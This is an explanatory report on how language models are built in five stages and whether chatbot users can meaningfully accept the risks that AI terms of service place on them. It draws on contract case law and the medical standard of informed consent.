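# Which Stages of Building a Language Model Users Bear Risk For, and Whether They Can Accept It

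## How a language model is built and what users see of it

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude let people type a question to such a model in a chat window and get an answer within seconds. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

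A user is a consumer of the finished service who had no part in building it. The developer trains the model. The provider runs the service and has the contract with the user. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, are each both developer and provider.

Before a user types a first message, the developer has decided which texts the model learned from, how software split those texts into pieces, and what counted as a good answer during training. These choices affect users, and terms of service generally treat users as having accepted the risks. Whether users have accepted them, or could, depends a good deal on how much of the process an ordinary person can see from a chat window.

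In an invented case, a woman who pays a monthly subscription for a chatbot asks it in Burmese whether she can take two medicines together. It wrongly replies, in fluent Burmese, that she can. She takes both and spends two nights in hospital.

### The five stages

Accounts of model-building divide the work differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists six steps, from data collection through two rounds of training to monitoring the live service. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) lists five, starting with people creating the data. Neither has a separate entry for tokenization, which cuts text into pieces, though how this is done affects speakers of some languages far more than others. This report adds tokenization and treats everything after training as one stage, which gives five stages: data collection, tokenization,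 pretraining, fine-tuning, and deployment.

Much of the detailed public knowledge about these stages comes from a few projects that publish nearly everything, including Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. Most developers publish less. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even developers who release a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) typically withhold the data, the code and the training recipe. Apertus and Olmo 3 are less capable than the leading commercial models, so their figures are a better guide to the kind of work involved than to its scale.

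The developer first collects data by copying text from the web and buying or borrowing other collections, then filters out duplicates, harmful material and private details. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for the first Apertus models, which covered 1,811 languages and was roughly 40% non-English. The team also removed pages from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies made before the opt-out. Another team could have chosen differently. Anthropic says its sources include public web pages collected by its crawler, third-party datasets, and chats from users who have agreed to this use. It described the training data for the Claude 4 models as "a proprietary mix", in a passage that Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces.

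Users see little of how a model was built. They may notice that it handles some subjects well and others badly, but the chat window doesn't show why. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers one model, Claude Opus 5, but it is a separate document that a subscriber would have to look for.

The next step is tokenization. A model reads text as tokens, which are often pieces of words, and its developer has to fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. The usual method fills the list with character sequences that are common in a sample of text, so text in a language that was scarce in the sample tends to be split into smaller pieces. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the tokenizers (the programs that split the text) of several existing models on 55 languages. They adapted one from the French company Mistral, with 131,072 entries, partly because the number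 of tokens it needed for equivalent text varied least across languages. Their model therefore inherited a decision made by another developer. Users never see the tokens, but many services measure usage in them, so a Burmese speaker might notice only that she reaches a usage limit sooner than an English speaker would.

Pretraining takes the most computing power. The model starts as random numbers. Training software gives it a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next token with the real one, and adjusts the numbers so that the guess would have been slightly better. The software repeats this through the whole collection of text. Leading developers run this process for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a far smaller project, with about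 47 days of pretraining on as many as 1,024 chips, then about nine days for all later training.

The developer's research staff set the size of the model, the mixture of texts and the method of scoring, and some of their choices are very detailed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, for instance, left about 2% of tokens out of the scoring so that the model would be less able to recite its training text word for word. Pretraining gives the model the fluency that users see, along with a large stock of apparent facts without sources. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, a trained model has no access to the original data, so it can't look up where a statement came from. A provider can add web search later, but its links lead to pages the search found, which may be unrelated to what the model learned in training.

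A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning, meaning all the later training that shapes behaviour, makes it answer instead. Developers show the model examples of good replies, train it on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and reward it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Xu and colleagues used all of these methods and, for the smaller of their two models, added a round of training on a published charter of principles. The developer decides what counts as a good answer during fine-tuning, though paid raters and other models may do much of the judging.

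Fine-tuning also uses a narrower range of data than pretraining. The first Apertus models were pretrained on text in 1,811 languages but fine-tuned in only about 149, so for most of those languages they had few or no examples of how to hold a conversation. Users see more of the effects of fine-tuning than of any other stage, because it shapes how confident a reply sounds, whether it recommends seeing a doctor, and what the model refuses to discuss. However, users don't see who made those choices.

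Deployment is everything a provider does to run the trained model as a service. This includes adding hidden instructions before the user's message, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, connecting the model to other software, and updating the service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a service that combined several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The provider need not be the model's developer. For example, a shop may run its customer service chatbot on a model it had no part in training.

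Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much deployment alone can change what users get. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which Anthropic acknowledges will block some harmless requests. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. A Fable user might therefore get a refusal that comes from the product version and has little to do with what the model can do. Users see deployment in things like that refusal, a model's name in a menu, or small print under the text box.

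### Where the wrong answer came from

Any of the five stages could have contributed to the wrong answer the subscriber received. The developer may have collected very little Burmese writing about medicines. The tokenizer may have broken the drug names into fragments that the model handled poorly. Pretraining may have left the model with a plausible guess instead of a fact, and fine-tuning may have taught it to state guesses confidently. The provider could have connected the service to a database of drug interactions, but may not have.

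There is some reason to suspect that the language was the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts and in those with limited digital resources. It also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Neither result concerns medicines, but Burmese has a non-Latin script and far less text online than English. Even if the language was the cause, that wouldn't show which stage was responsible, since data collection, tokenization and fine-tuning can all produce a gap between languages.

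The subscriber can't tell which stage went wrong either, because the one sentence on her screen would read the same in every case. The stages also don't fail separately. Bommasani and colleagues warn that systems adapted from a model inherit its flaws, but also note that later precautions can make a flawed model tolerable. A gap in the data might have done her no harm if the provider had caught it with a filter, so it isn't obvious that a single stage is the cause.

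Experts would also have trouble without the right materials. Ettinger and colleagues released saved copies of Olmo 3 from each stage of training, so a researcher could put the same Burmese question to each copy and look for the stage where the answer changed. Only the developer can run that test on a closed commercial model. A subscriber would probably not know to ask for it, since few users know how these models work.

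### Three ways to bear a risk

The subscriber plainly bore the risk of a wrong answer. That statement can mean three different things.

Saying that a user bears a risk can mean that she suffers the harm and ends up in the hospital. It can mean that nobody owes her compensation, so she pays the bill and loses two days' wages. Or it can mean that other people hold her responsible and say she should have asked a pharmacist.

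All three may fall on the same person, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can also fall on different people. Suppose she had asked the question for her father and given him the pills. He would have suffered the illness, the family might well have held her responsible, and his insurer might have paid the hospital bill.

The distinction matters because an agreement can change only some of these things. A contract can at most settle who pays for an illness and who is responsible for it; it cannot move the illness from one person to another. So when a provider treats its users as having accepted a risk, the dispute is about compensation and responsibility.

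Accepting a risk is also different from bearing it. To accept a risk is to agree to bear it in a way that changes what others owe you. Suppose a tenant's upstairs neighbour installs a bath badly. The tenant now bears the risk of a flooded ceiling, probably without knowing the bath exists. The tenant hasn't accepted this risk, so bearing it doesn't change what the neighbour owes if the ceiling comes down. If the neighbour had first explained the state of the pipes and offered to pay part of the rent, and the tenant had agreed, what the neighbour owes might be different, even though the damage would be the same.

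### Why the question is about users

A language model can hurt people other than its users. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) sorts harms partly by when they arise, and several arise before a model has any users, such as violations of privacy in the training data and poor treatment of the workers who label that data.

The people whose words or personal details end up in training data are its data subjects. Bommasani and colleagues observe that people create all data and that most of it is at least implicitly about people, whether or not it was meant for training a model. Most data subjects have not consented to this use. The opt-outs that Hernández-Cano and colleagues respected belong to website owners, so someone who described an illness on a patients' forum ten years ago can't use them. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, covered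 the personal data and privacy rights of people who were not registered users. People who find such a notice are informed but not asked for their consent.

Third parties are people harmed by an output that somebody else requested, such as the father who takes the pills or a person about whom a chatbot invents a crime. They may never have used the service or even heard of it.

A user cannot accept a risk on behalf of either group. By agreeing to the terms, the subscriber can give up, at most, her own claims. She cannot give up her father's claims or agree to the use of a stranger's forum post. One person can be in more than one position, and the subscriber may have posted on that forum herself, but agreeing to a chat service's terms years later would not mean she had agreed to the use of her post.

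Of the three groups, only users have an agreement with the provider, so if anybody outside the industry has accepted the risks of upstream choices, users have. A paying subscriber is about the strongest example for the provider, because she signed up deliberately and gets something in return. Many users have done less. Bommasani and colleagues note that language models often reach people through upgrades to products they already use, as when Google built one into its search engine, and a person who searched the next day had made no new decision.

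## What the terms of service ask users to accept

A user's agreement with a provider is usually a long web page called terms of service or terms of use. Much of it covers passwords, billing and forbidden uses. The shorter parts about risk consist mainly of five kinds of clause: a disclaimer of warranties, a statement that people use the service at their own risk, a cap on what the provider will pay, an indemnity, and a right for the provider to make changes later. Readers can usually find these clauses by searching the page for "as is", "risk", "liable", "indemnify" and "changes".

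OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) on 8 October 2025. Both contain all five clauses, though OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations for an indemnity. Both companies acknowledge that local law may override some of this wording, and OpenAI has separate terms for Europe.

### Reading the clauses

A warranty is a promise about the quality of something sold. The law often adds basic warranties to a sale even when the seller makes none, and a warranty disclaimer is an attempt to remove them. OpenAI supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that they will be accurate or free of errors. Anthropic uses the same phrase, and the warranties it disclaims include accuracy, reliability and fitness for a particular purpose. Under either set of terms, the subscriber who asked about her two medicines could hardly argue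 that she paid for correct answers and got a wrong one, because the provider never promised correct answers.

Anthropic's customers use its services "solely at your own risk", and OpenAI's customers agree that any use of outputs is "at your sole risk". This wording is aimed mainly at claims of negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A negligence claim doesn't depend on a promise. If the developer had carelessly thrown away most of the Burmese medical writing it had collected, the subscriber could complain of that carelessness unless she had agreed to run the risk. Anthropic names negligence among the kinds of claim for which it excludes damages, while OpenAI's terms don't contain the word.

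Both companies also include a clause about checking outputs. OpenAI's users agree not to treat output as their only source of factual information or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic's users accept that they should check outputs independently, and that an answer may look accurate only because it is detailed and specific. Such a warning is useful, but if the subscriber complained, the provider could also reply that she had agreed to ask a pharmacist. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), an additional document that it updated on 13 November 2026, also describes the services as not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

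A liability cap limits how much the provider will pay if a claim succeeds. OpenAI's cap is $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's is the same, except that it counts only six months of payments. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and someone on a free plan could recover at most $100 from either. These amounts would usually cover only a small fraction of the bill for two nights in an American hospital.

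Besides capping liability, the terms exclude whole categories of loss. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, meaning knock-on losses such as profits lost because a service gave a wrong answer. Anthropic excludes direct losses as well, "even if the damages are foreseeable". Read literally, Anthropic's exclusion leaves nothing for its cap to limit, so the cap seems to matter mainly where a court won't apply the exclusion.

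The indemnity can make the user pay the provider. Anthropic's individual customers promise to cover the company's losses from claims connected with their use of the service, including reasonable legal fees. Suppose the subscriber had given the pills to her father and he had sued the company. The indemnity would not affect his rights, but if he won, it would, as written, oblige her to repay what the company had lost.

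Finally, the provider can change the terms. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice before changing its terms in ways that materially harm users, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Anthropic may revise its terms at its discretion, and treats people who keep using the service after a revision as having agreed. It also reserves the right to modify the service itself at any time without notice. Users of either provider can leave if they object to new terms. They therefore take on the risk that the service will change after they have judged it acceptable.

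Under these clauses, users take on more responsibility as the products do more. OpenAI sells personal agents called dots, which can send email and make purchases through a user's accounts. The *Service terms* make users responsible for what their dots do, for supervising them as closely as the task warrants, and for any transactions the dots make on their behalf. If the subscriber's agent had gone on to order both medicines, she would have been responsible for the order.

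### How common the clauses are

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms are typical in most of these respects. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, law professors Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 products. They combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products that interested its clients, then removed products that relied mainly on private contracts and some that raised different copyright questions. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two read each set.

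The sample includes chatbots and tools that make images, music and video, and it gives a little-known app the same weight as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe how companies in this business write their terms, but they don't measure the share of all users who have agreed to a particular clause.

| Clause | Products out of 86 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
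| Excludes some categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Lets one party change the terms alone | 83 | 96.5% |
| Requires the user to indemnify the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| Voids negligence claims or assigns the risk to the user | 73 | 84.9% |
| Fixes or caps damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Promises that the provider will indemnify the user | 2 | 2.3% |

Some of these rows cover a range of wording. In the negligence row, which has 73 products, users of some products accept only that they act at their own risk, while the makers of others disclaim all liability for anything that results from use. Newman and Sawicki believe these broader disclaimers go further than anything earlier studies had found, and that it is unclear whether they are enforceable.

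The caps vary too. In 41 products the cap combined a fixed sum with the amount the user had paid, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do. In another 24 it was only the amount paid, which is zero for someone on a free plan. In seven it was only a fixed sum, between $50 and $500.

Of the 83 products whose terms one party could change alone, 76 expressly gave that power to the provider. In 47, the provider didn't have to give meaningful notice. Some companies promised only to update the "last revised" date at the top of the page, which would alert only customers who kept checking it.

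Newman and Sawicki also counted merger clauses, which make the written terms the whole agreement, so that a user can't rely on promises the company made elsewhere. They found these clauses in the terms of 58 products, and OpenAI's terms include one. The terms of 50 products combined a merger clause with a warranty exclusion and a clause against negligence claims. A user of one of those products would have trouble complaining that the company broke a promise made outside the terms, that the product was poor, or that the company was careless.

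The AI companies' terms were milder on some points than those of other online businesses. About 55% of the products had an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Newman and Sawicki compare this with 66% in an earlier survey of online terms in other industries. OpenAI's customers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account.

Newman and Sawicki worry most about the indemnities for copyright claims. American law allows damages of up to $30,000 for each work, even when the infringement was innocent. If a jury awarded $300,000 against a provider over ten infringing outputs, the provider could demand the whole sum from the user who had prompted them. The two promises to indemnify users, from Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, cover only copyright claims. Newman and Sawicki concede that a company has good commercial reasons not to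 bankrupt its customers, but they note that the American record industry sued individual file-sharers in the 2000s. They add that if an AI company failed, whoever was collecting money for its creditors might feel obliged to pursue former users. They don't report a case in which this has happened to an AI user, so the risk is mostly theoretical for now.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked at fewer services more closely, from the position of a consumer in the European Union. In November 2025, they archived the 21 documents that made up the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek. Two people reviewed each service's terms using a list of 59 questions and settled their disagreements with a third person who had experience of legal documents. The sample is small but includes some of the most widely used services, so the study complements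 the broader survey well.

All six providers made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs followed the provider's rules, such as being lawful and not harmful. They also made users liable if an output led to a complaint from someone else. None explained how users could control what the model produced. In principle, a user could lose her account over a sentence she hadn't wanted the model to write.

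All six also disclaimed warranties, and none gave any measure of how accurate or reliable the service was. Google's terms, then dated May 2024, lacked the explicit "as is" statement that the other five had, but Pandit and colleagues still counted them as disclaiming warranties. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) took effect in the United States on 30 July 2026, so the finding about the 2024 terms may not describe what American users agree to now. The project's results page, AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use*, records that all six sets of terms mentioned technical problems such as inaccuracy, but it records no warning in any of them about specific harms to the user.

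Pandit and colleagues conclude from the disclaimers that either the services can't reach a good standard or the providers are avoiding duties they would otherwise owe under European consumer law. A third possibility is that a company can't honestly promise a standard that holds for every question because its model is good at most things and unreliable at a few, as the large gaps between languages suggest. That would be a reason not to guarantee correct answers, but not a reason to leave out every measure of quality, since the company could still report how often its answers are right.

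### Where the wording comes from

Very little of this language is new. AI companies adopted a way of making contracts that software companies developed for programs sold in boxes.

Those companies put the licence inside the plastic-wrapped box and treated opening or using the product as agreement to it. Lawyers call this shrinkwrap. The best-known American case is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings, which it sold on discs to the public for about $150 and to businesses for more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version and resold the listings online, which the licence forbade. A federal appeals court held him to the licence. There was a notice on the box that it contained terms, the program had displayed them on his screen, and he could have returned the product if he disliked them.

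Clickwrap replaced the plastic with a button marked "I agree". Newman and Sawicki quote the law professor Mark Lemley, who found in 2006 that every court to consider clickwrap had enforced it. But in *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), another federal appeals court refused to send users to arbitration under licence terms that appeared only further down the page, below the button for downloading a free program. The users had sued Netscape, alleging that the program had monitored their activity. The court ruled for them on arbitration because a reasonably careful person would not have known that the terms existed.

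Under the two cases, the main question is whether the user had notice of the terms. An American court can hold someone to terms she never read if she had a fair chance to learn of them and did something that counted as agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on this, since they treat using their services as agreement. Whether this kind of agreement is consent in any fuller sense is a separate question.

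Hardly anyone reads the terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that about 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence agreement, and some of those may not have read it. The study predates today's AI chatbots, and people might be more careful with a service they ask about their health. Still, the rate would have to be fifty times higher for even one user in ten to open the terms.

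The phrase "as is" comes from the law on selling goods. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted with some variations, a merchant's goods normally carry an implied promise that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. The seller can remove that promise by selling the goods "as is", or by using wording that mentions "merchantability" and, if written, is conspicuous. This is why so many disclaimers are in capital letters. Anthropic explains that it uses capitals "to make sure that you see it". Newman and Sawicki found that the AI terms in their sample generally used conspicuous text, the word "merchantability" and the phrase "as is". Online services have adopted this wording, although it is less settled how far the Code's sales rules, which were written for goods, apply to them.

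Selling "as is" makes good sense for a second-hand car, because the buyer can inspect it with a mechanic, offer less money, and drive away the same car she inspected. A chatbot subscriber can try out some questions, but she can't examine the training data or the tokenizer. The provider also keeps the right to alter the service afterwards, so she is in effect accepting later versions as well as the current one.

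### Whether the case for these clauses fits a language model

There is a respectable argument for letting software makers limit their liability. Anthropic makes it briefly when it says it would not offer its services on these terms without the limits. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the *ProCD* opinion, warned that prices would rise sharply if every software sale carried a broad warranty and full liability for knock-on losses. A program is cheap to copy but can do great damage in the wrong setting. The customer knows whether they will use a spreadsheet to plan a wedding or a bridge, but the maker doesn't. It may be cheaper for everyone if the bridge-builder double-checks the figures and buys insurance than if the maker charges the wedding planner for the risk of a collapsed bridge.

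The point about price partly applies here. Unlimited liability for every wrong answer could well end free access to a service as widely used as ChatGPT. But how much prices would rise depends on how often people are badly hurt. Suppose one user in a million lost $20,000 each year through the provider's fault. Covering those losses would cost two cents per user a year. If it were one in a thousand, the cost would be $20 per user, a serious sum for a free service. These numbers are invented, but the provider is much better placed than any user to find out the real ones.

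Paying doesn't get an ordinary user much more protection either. Pandit and colleagues found that each of the six services applied the same terms to free and paying customers. A higher fee can raise the liability cap a little, because the cap depends partly on what the user has paid, but it comes with no promise of quality. Businesses get more protection from OpenAI, which promises in its *Service terms* to indemnify Enterprise customers, and companies that build on its models, against claims that an output infringes intellectual property. OpenAI can evidently put a price on at least one risk that comes partly from its choice of training data. Copyright claims may be easier to estimate than injuries, so this doesn't prove that it could do the same for a subscriber's medical costs.

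The argument that providers can't foresee how people will use their models is weaker. They can't predict what a particular person will type, but they can know what kinds of questions people ask. OpenAI has a section on medical use in its terms and sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare organisations, so it must expect questions about taking two medicines together. Anthropic's terms explicitly exclude liability for foreseeable damage too, which this argument can't justify.

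The remaining argument is that users control their own use. The subscriber did control much of hers, since she chose to ask a chatbot about medicines instead of a pharmacist, and she swallowed the pills. A clause warning her to check important answers is fair enough, at least if she sees it. Newman and Sawicki take a similar view of copyright. They think it may be unfair to make a provider pay when a user has deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

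But she had no control over the answer itself. A wrong total in a spreadsheet often comes from a formula the customer typed, whereas the subscriber asked a sensible question and everything that led to the wrong answer happened on the company's side. Pandit and colleagues point out that the provider also adds hidden instructions to whatever the user writes, and that someone who gets a bad output can do little except reword the question and hope for a better answer. Newman and Sawicki note that because the same prompt can produce different outputs, a user may be unable to predict or avoid one that infringes copyright.

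Customers never controlled a spreadsheet's code either, yet courts have generally let makers disclaim liability for their own bugs. This suggests that the argument from control was never a complete defence of software licences. Language models differ from spreadsheets partly in degree. A spreadsheet has a manual, so a customer can show that it adds up a column wrongly. None of the six services that Pandit and colleagues studied described its functions or quality in its terms, so users have no agreed standard to measure an answer against. Fine-tuning also shapes how confident an answer sounds, which affects whether a user thinks to check it.

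So the argument from control supports leaving users with the risks of how they use a model much more strongly than it supports leaving them with the risks of how somebody else built it. The standard consumer clauses don't separate the two, because "any use of outputs" covers both a user who ignored a clear warning and one who received a false answer, stated confidently, to a routine question. The two can be separated, as in OpenAI's indemnity for business customers, which doesn't apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, switched off or ignored the safety features, or altered the output afterwards. Outside those and a few other exceptions, OpenAI bears the cost. Its consumer terms don't divide the risk of a wrong answer about medicines in that way.

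## When accepting a risk counts: the standard from medicine

Surgeons routinely do things that would be serious assaults if the patient had not agreed to them. Medicine therefore has more detailed rules than most fields about when a person's agreement counts and how much it covers. The standard is informed consent, which is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after learning what matters to the decision.

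According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, an ancient Greek text attributed to Hippocrates advised doctors to conceal most things from their patients, and informed consent became the dominant doctrine only during the twentieth century. Medicine now has a well-tested account of what accepting a risk of injury involves. That account is useful when a chatbot provider treats a user as having accepted such a risk, even though medical law doesn't hold the provider to a surgeon's obligations.

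### What makes consent valid

Consent must come from someone able to decide, an ability that lawyers and doctors call competence or capacity. An unconscious patient lacks it, so a relative may decide instead, or doctors may follow instructions the patient gave earlier.

The doctor must also disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them. Many people who join drug trials don't understand that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not help them, even when researchers explain this plainly. Philosophers disagree about whether such people have validly consented. Some think consent requires real understanding. Others, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, think it is enough that the researchers were honest and gave them a fair opportunity to understand.

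Consent must also be voluntary. It usually is not when someone agrees under a threat to make them seriously worse off. Cases where a person lacks good alternatives are harder. A patient who will die without an unpleasant drug has no decent alternative to taking it, yet her doctor can surely give it to her if she agrees. One proposed solution is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly narrows a person's options, as a robber's does.

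Finally, people consent to an act under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor examine his testicles for cancer has agreed to a medical examination, but not to the same touching for some other purpose. Likewise, the subscriber who received a wrong answer about her two medicines agreed to use a service that can make mistakes. It is much less clear that she agreed to use one whose developer had carelessly thrown away most of its Burmese medical texts, if that is what happened.

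### Which risks a doctor has to mention

No doctor can mention everything, so courts have used three standards to decide what a patient should be told: what doctors customarily say, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. The best-known argument for the reasonable-patient standard is in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

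In February 1959, a neurosurgeon named William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist with pain between his shoulder blades. Canterbury said Spence never told him the operation could cause paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he couldn't move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis even without an accident such as a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because some might refuse surgery they needed.

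The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury, and the appeals court ordered a new trial. The appeals court held that a risk is material, and that the doctor should normally disclose it, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding. Severity counts as well as probability, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material. Doctors needn't mention dangers that most people already know about, such as infection. The court rejected medical custom as the standard for disclosure because it doubted that a real custom existed and thought such a rule would let doctors decide what patients could know. It also didn't require doctors to disclose whatever an individual patient might care about, since they would have to guess.

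The D.C. Circuit allowed exceptions for emergencies in which the patient can't consent and for patients whom the information itself would seriously harm. A doctor can't use the second exception merely because the patient might refuse the treatment. A patient could recover money only if the undisclosed risk came about and a prudent person who had known of it would probably have refused the treatment.

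British law reached a similar position in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). An obstetrician had not told Nadine Montgomery of a 9–10% risk of a serious complication during birth. According to the Legal Action Group's summary, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor did not mention the risk because most women who heard of it chose a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The complication occurred, and the child suffered a brain injury. The seven judges held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. According to the PNBA's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a barristers' summary, the judges saw disclosure as a question of patient autonomy, which courts should decide instead of medical experts.

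Both doctors kept quiet about the risk partly because they feared that an informed patient would choose differently. Under the material-risk test, having that fear is close to admitting that the risk was material.

The same reasoning can apply to a chatbot. Suppose a provider knew that its model gave wrong answers to one in 500 questions about medicines in English but one in 20 in Burmese (both figures are invented). A reasonable Burmese speaker would want to know this, and might well ring a pharmacist instead. A notice that chatbots can make mistakes, which she probably knew already, would not include the error rate that might change her mind.

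### Why medicine asks for consent

The simplest reason for requiring consent is that it protects patients, who usually care more about their own welfare than a doctor does and know things about their lives that a doctor doesn't. But protection can't be the whole reason, because doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion even when she may die without it.

A second reason is autonomy, meaning people's authority to run their own lives. This explains the Jehovah's Witness case better, but it also has difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His refusal isn't fully autonomous, yet the surgeon still may not operate on him by force.

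A third reason is to prevent abuses such as assault, deceit and coercion. On one version of this view, patients don't have to understand every risk, so long as they can easily get the information if they suspect something is wrong. This standard seems too weak on its own. If a doctor explains a serious risk clearly and honestly but then finds that the patient has misunderstood it, the doctor should try again, even though nobody deceived the patient.

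These reasons set different standards for terms of service. If consent exists to protect people, terms that hardly anyone opens do very little. The preventing-abuse view is the easiest for a provider to satisfy, because an honest page that anyone can find might be enough, provided it states the facts about the risk.

A fair objection to using the medical standard here is that most commercial sales carry no legal duty to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood it. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on the special trust that patients place in doctors, which it contrasted with ordinary dealings between strangers. Someone who buys a chatbot subscription is in some ways more like a shopper than a patient.

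However, medicine doesn't require the full consent procedure for everything. A nurse taking blood needn't explain the remote dangers of a clean needle, and a patient who holds out an arm has agreed clearly enough. The case for careful consent is stronger when the risk is larger, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. A similar scale would suit chatbots. A user who wants a limerick for a birthday card risks almost nothing, so a click is enough consent. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together is much closer to a patient, since a mistake could put her in hospital and she can't check the answer herself.

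### What a patient does not accept

A patient who agrees to surgery accepts its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the people responsible have taken due care. Due care means the precautions that a reasonable person in their position would take, given how likely and how serious the harm is. The patient hasn't agreed to a drunk surgeon or a dirty scalpel. If she gets an infection, she accepted that risk if the bacteria survived proper cleaning, but not if nobody cleaned the instruments.

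Canterbury sued over the undisclosed risk, and separately claimed that Spence had operated carelessly and that the hospital had looked after him badly. In a report after a second operation, Spence suggested that overly tight stitches might have caused the paralysis, though at the trial he thought otherwise. The hospital had left Canterbury unattended on a bed without a side rail. If Spence had explained the 1% risk and Canterbury had accepted it, that would not have been a defense against the claims about the stitches or the bed.

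Some hospitals have tried to get around this by asking patients to accept carelessness explicitly. When Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center in June 1956, he signed a document called "Conditions of Admission". It released the hospital from all liability for its employees' wrongful acts or omissions, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*. Tunkl later sued over the alleged negligence of two of the hospital's doctors, and his wife continued the case after he died. In 1963 the California Supreme Court held the release invalid because an agreement between a hospital and an incoming patient affects the public interest. It also found that the document was a contract of adhesion, a standard form that the weaker party can only accept or reject as written.

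The ruling concerned a hospital and rested on a California statute, so it doesn't settle what a software company can disclaim. But it shows that a clear written waiver, signed by a competent adult, can still fail to release the other party from liability for its carelessness.

Consent in medicine also comes after several other protections. Before a patient reads a consent form, a licensing body has checked the surgeon's training and a regulator has assessed the drugs. If the treatment is part of a study, an independent committee has normally reviewed its safety. The patient could not make these checks herself. Because others have made them, she can sensibly concentrate on whether the operation is worth the pain and the time off work.

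In some cases consent adds little to these protections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach. Few patients could judge a database's security, so asking for their consent may protect them less than good security and laws would. Users are in much the same position with training data and tokenizers. A warning about either would be most useful if someone competent had already checked the work, and a user who clicks "I agree" has little reason to assume that anyone outside the company has.

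### Whether people may choose not to know

Because so few people read online terms, many scholars conclude that agreeing to them means little. The law professor Daniel Solove gave four reasons in a 2013 article about privacy: people don't read privacy policies; if they read them, they don't understand them; if they understand them, they often lack the background knowledge to make an informed choice; and even with that knowledge, common errors of judgement may distort their decisions.

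*Online consent*, by the philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023), defends people who click to consent without reading. It starts from the right not to know, an idea from medical ethics. A patient may tell her doctor that she doesn't want the results of a test for dementia, and the doctor should normally respect that. If people may refuse an operation that would help them, they can presumably refuse information too, since that is usually a smaller matter.

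The argument also applies to the internet. A 2008 estimate put the cost of everyone reading the privacy policies they agree to at more than $780 billion in lost work. Chomanski and Lauwaert compare someone who skips a policy to someone who takes vitamins without studying the leaflet, since either may have reasonably decided that reading more isn't worth the trouble. They also cite surveys suggesting that people know the basics. In one, 89% of respondents knew that Google collected personal data about them, and 87% knew that it kept a record of their searches.

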